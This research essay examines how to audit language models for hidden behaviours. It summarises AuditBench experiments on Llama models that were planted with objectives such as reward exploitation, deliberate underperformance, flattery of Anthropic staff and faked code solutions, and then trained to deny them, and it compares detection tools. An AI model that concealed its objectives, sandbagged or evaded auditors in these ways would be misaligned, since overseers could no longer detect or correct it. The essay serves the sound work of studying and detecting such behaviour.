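Inferring goals and studying behaviour directly may be complementary approaches. Christiano argues this in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, in a discussion of *approval-directed* agents, which take whatever action their overseer would approve of most. Christiano was responding to other researchers' objection that learning goals is easier and more powerful than learning which decisions are good.

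He asks the reader to imagine trying to earn the approval of an alien overseer. A simple strategy is to watch the aliens, use IRL to work out what they value, and help them get it. An approval-directed agent can adopt this strategy, so in the long run it should do about as well as an agent that always relies on IRL. It can also abandon the inferred values when it expects the overseer to object to the result. It needs only a little direct feedback to confirm general ideas such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes", and can learn the rest from ordinary behaviour.

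Approval-direction is weakest when the agent is much more capable than its overseer, who may be unable to judge its actions. Christiano hopes the overseer could get help from another approval-directed agent. The alternative, using IRL to plan better than people do, runs into the easy goal inference problem.

His argument is about building agents, but much of it applies to auditing them. An auditor can use a recovered reward to make a first guess about what a model will do, then correct the guess by running the model. The reward doesn't need to be the right one, as long as it leads to useful tests and the auditor gives it up when the results contradict it. But auditors have limited time, so a tool that suggests bad ideas can leave them worse off.

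### Audits of models with planted behaviours

The most direct way to test a tool is to plant an unwanted behaviour in a model and see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one such exercise, run by Marks and others in 2025, three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. In another, investigators with access to only the models' inputs and outputs could not identify which models were deliberately underperforming.

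Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and 56 target models. They trained each target, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model, by one of two methods, not to admit its behaviour.

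The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target and use one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. There were 16 runs for each model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Unformatted text for the target to continue, in bulk | 58.0% |
| Messages the target writes as if it were the user, in bulk | 53.2% |
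| Opening words forced on the target's response, in bulk | 51.6% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

For the three most successful tools, a separate model wrote many varied inputs and collected the target's outputs. Without that model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator often didn't use them.

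In one planted behaviour, much like the flattery of a single company's employees, the target gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, and no tool that used internal activations helped. But when the target had to write messages as the user, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then tested how it treated such users. Among the models with weaker training against confessing, this worked in 15 of 16 runs on the one trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. This is a good way to find behaviours with rare triggers without recovering a reward function.

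Inspecting activations helped in some other cases. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, ordinary chat succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Beigi and colleagues used to decompose their reward, succeeded in 8, and a tool that describes activations in words succeeded in 14. But on the hardest targets, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

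Some tools failed even though they produced relevant evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't test for faked solutions. The honesty tool made targets admit to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. A reward broken down into features could cause the same problems. Even if the right feature had a large weight, somebody would have to work out what it meant and how to test it. Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap between producing evidence and using it may narrow as investigators become more capable.

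None of the 13 tool configurations in AuditBench infers a reward, so its results are not evidence for or against inferring one. The main extraction experiments don't provide that evidence either, because the researchers already knew the reward or had examples of the flaw.

### A comparison that would settle the question

AuditBench could be adapted to test reward extraction, but it would need different target models. Its models learned their planted behaviours by imitation, so no reward for those behaviours existed during training. A fair test would add models trained by reinforcement learning on a reward with a planted flaw, the case extraction methods are designed for. Some flaws should affect many responses and others only a few. The test should also include models with no planted behaviour, to measure how often each method gives a false positive.

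Extraction methods that compare an aligned model with its base model have access to more information than an investigator who can only chat with the aligned model. Some of the methods they are tested against should therefore have access to the base model too. Every method should use the same investigator and the same total compute, including any used to fit the reward.

| What the investigator gets instead of a recovered reward | What it would mean if the reward did better |
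|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | The reward, or the access needed to fit it, is useful |
| Many varied inputs, as in AuditBench's best tools | The reward beats the strongest known behavioural method |
| Responses from the aligned and base models, side by side | The benefit doesn't come just from having the base model |
| The same responses, sorted by log-ratio | A separate reward network adds something to the direct calculation |
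| The reward network's report with its scores shuffled | The scores matter, not just the examples that accompany them |

The main outcome should be how often the investigator's *first* guess is correct. AuditBench counts a success if any of ten guesses is correct, so it doesn't penalise a tool for suggesting up to nine wrong ideas as well. A second outcome should be how well the investigator predicts the target's responses to new prompts, including ones that trigger the planted behaviour. This would distinguish an investigator who understood the behaviour from one who only guessed its name.

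The test also needs enough different models. Sixteen runs on one model are not sixteen independent results, because some behaviours are found every time and others almost never. In the worst case, where all runs on a model agree, a success rate of 35.5% over 56 models has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A gain of two or three points would then be weak evidence of an improvement, although testing every method on the same models would make the comparison more precise.

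The equivalent test for explanation would use people. One group would study a recovered reward while another spent the same time reading the model's responses, and both would then predict how the model responds to new prompts. For forecasts about situations that researchers can't stage, the best available substitute is the held-out prediction test in situations they can.

Reward extraction is most likely to work on models trained with a flawed reward whose effects are common, because the flaw then appears throughout the data and comes from a definite reward function. If extraction works no better on these models than comparing the two models' responses side by side, auditors would do better to spend their time reading the responses. If it works better on these models but fails on rare triggers, it would be worth using after a search for unusual prompts, to work out what the responses to them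 have in common.
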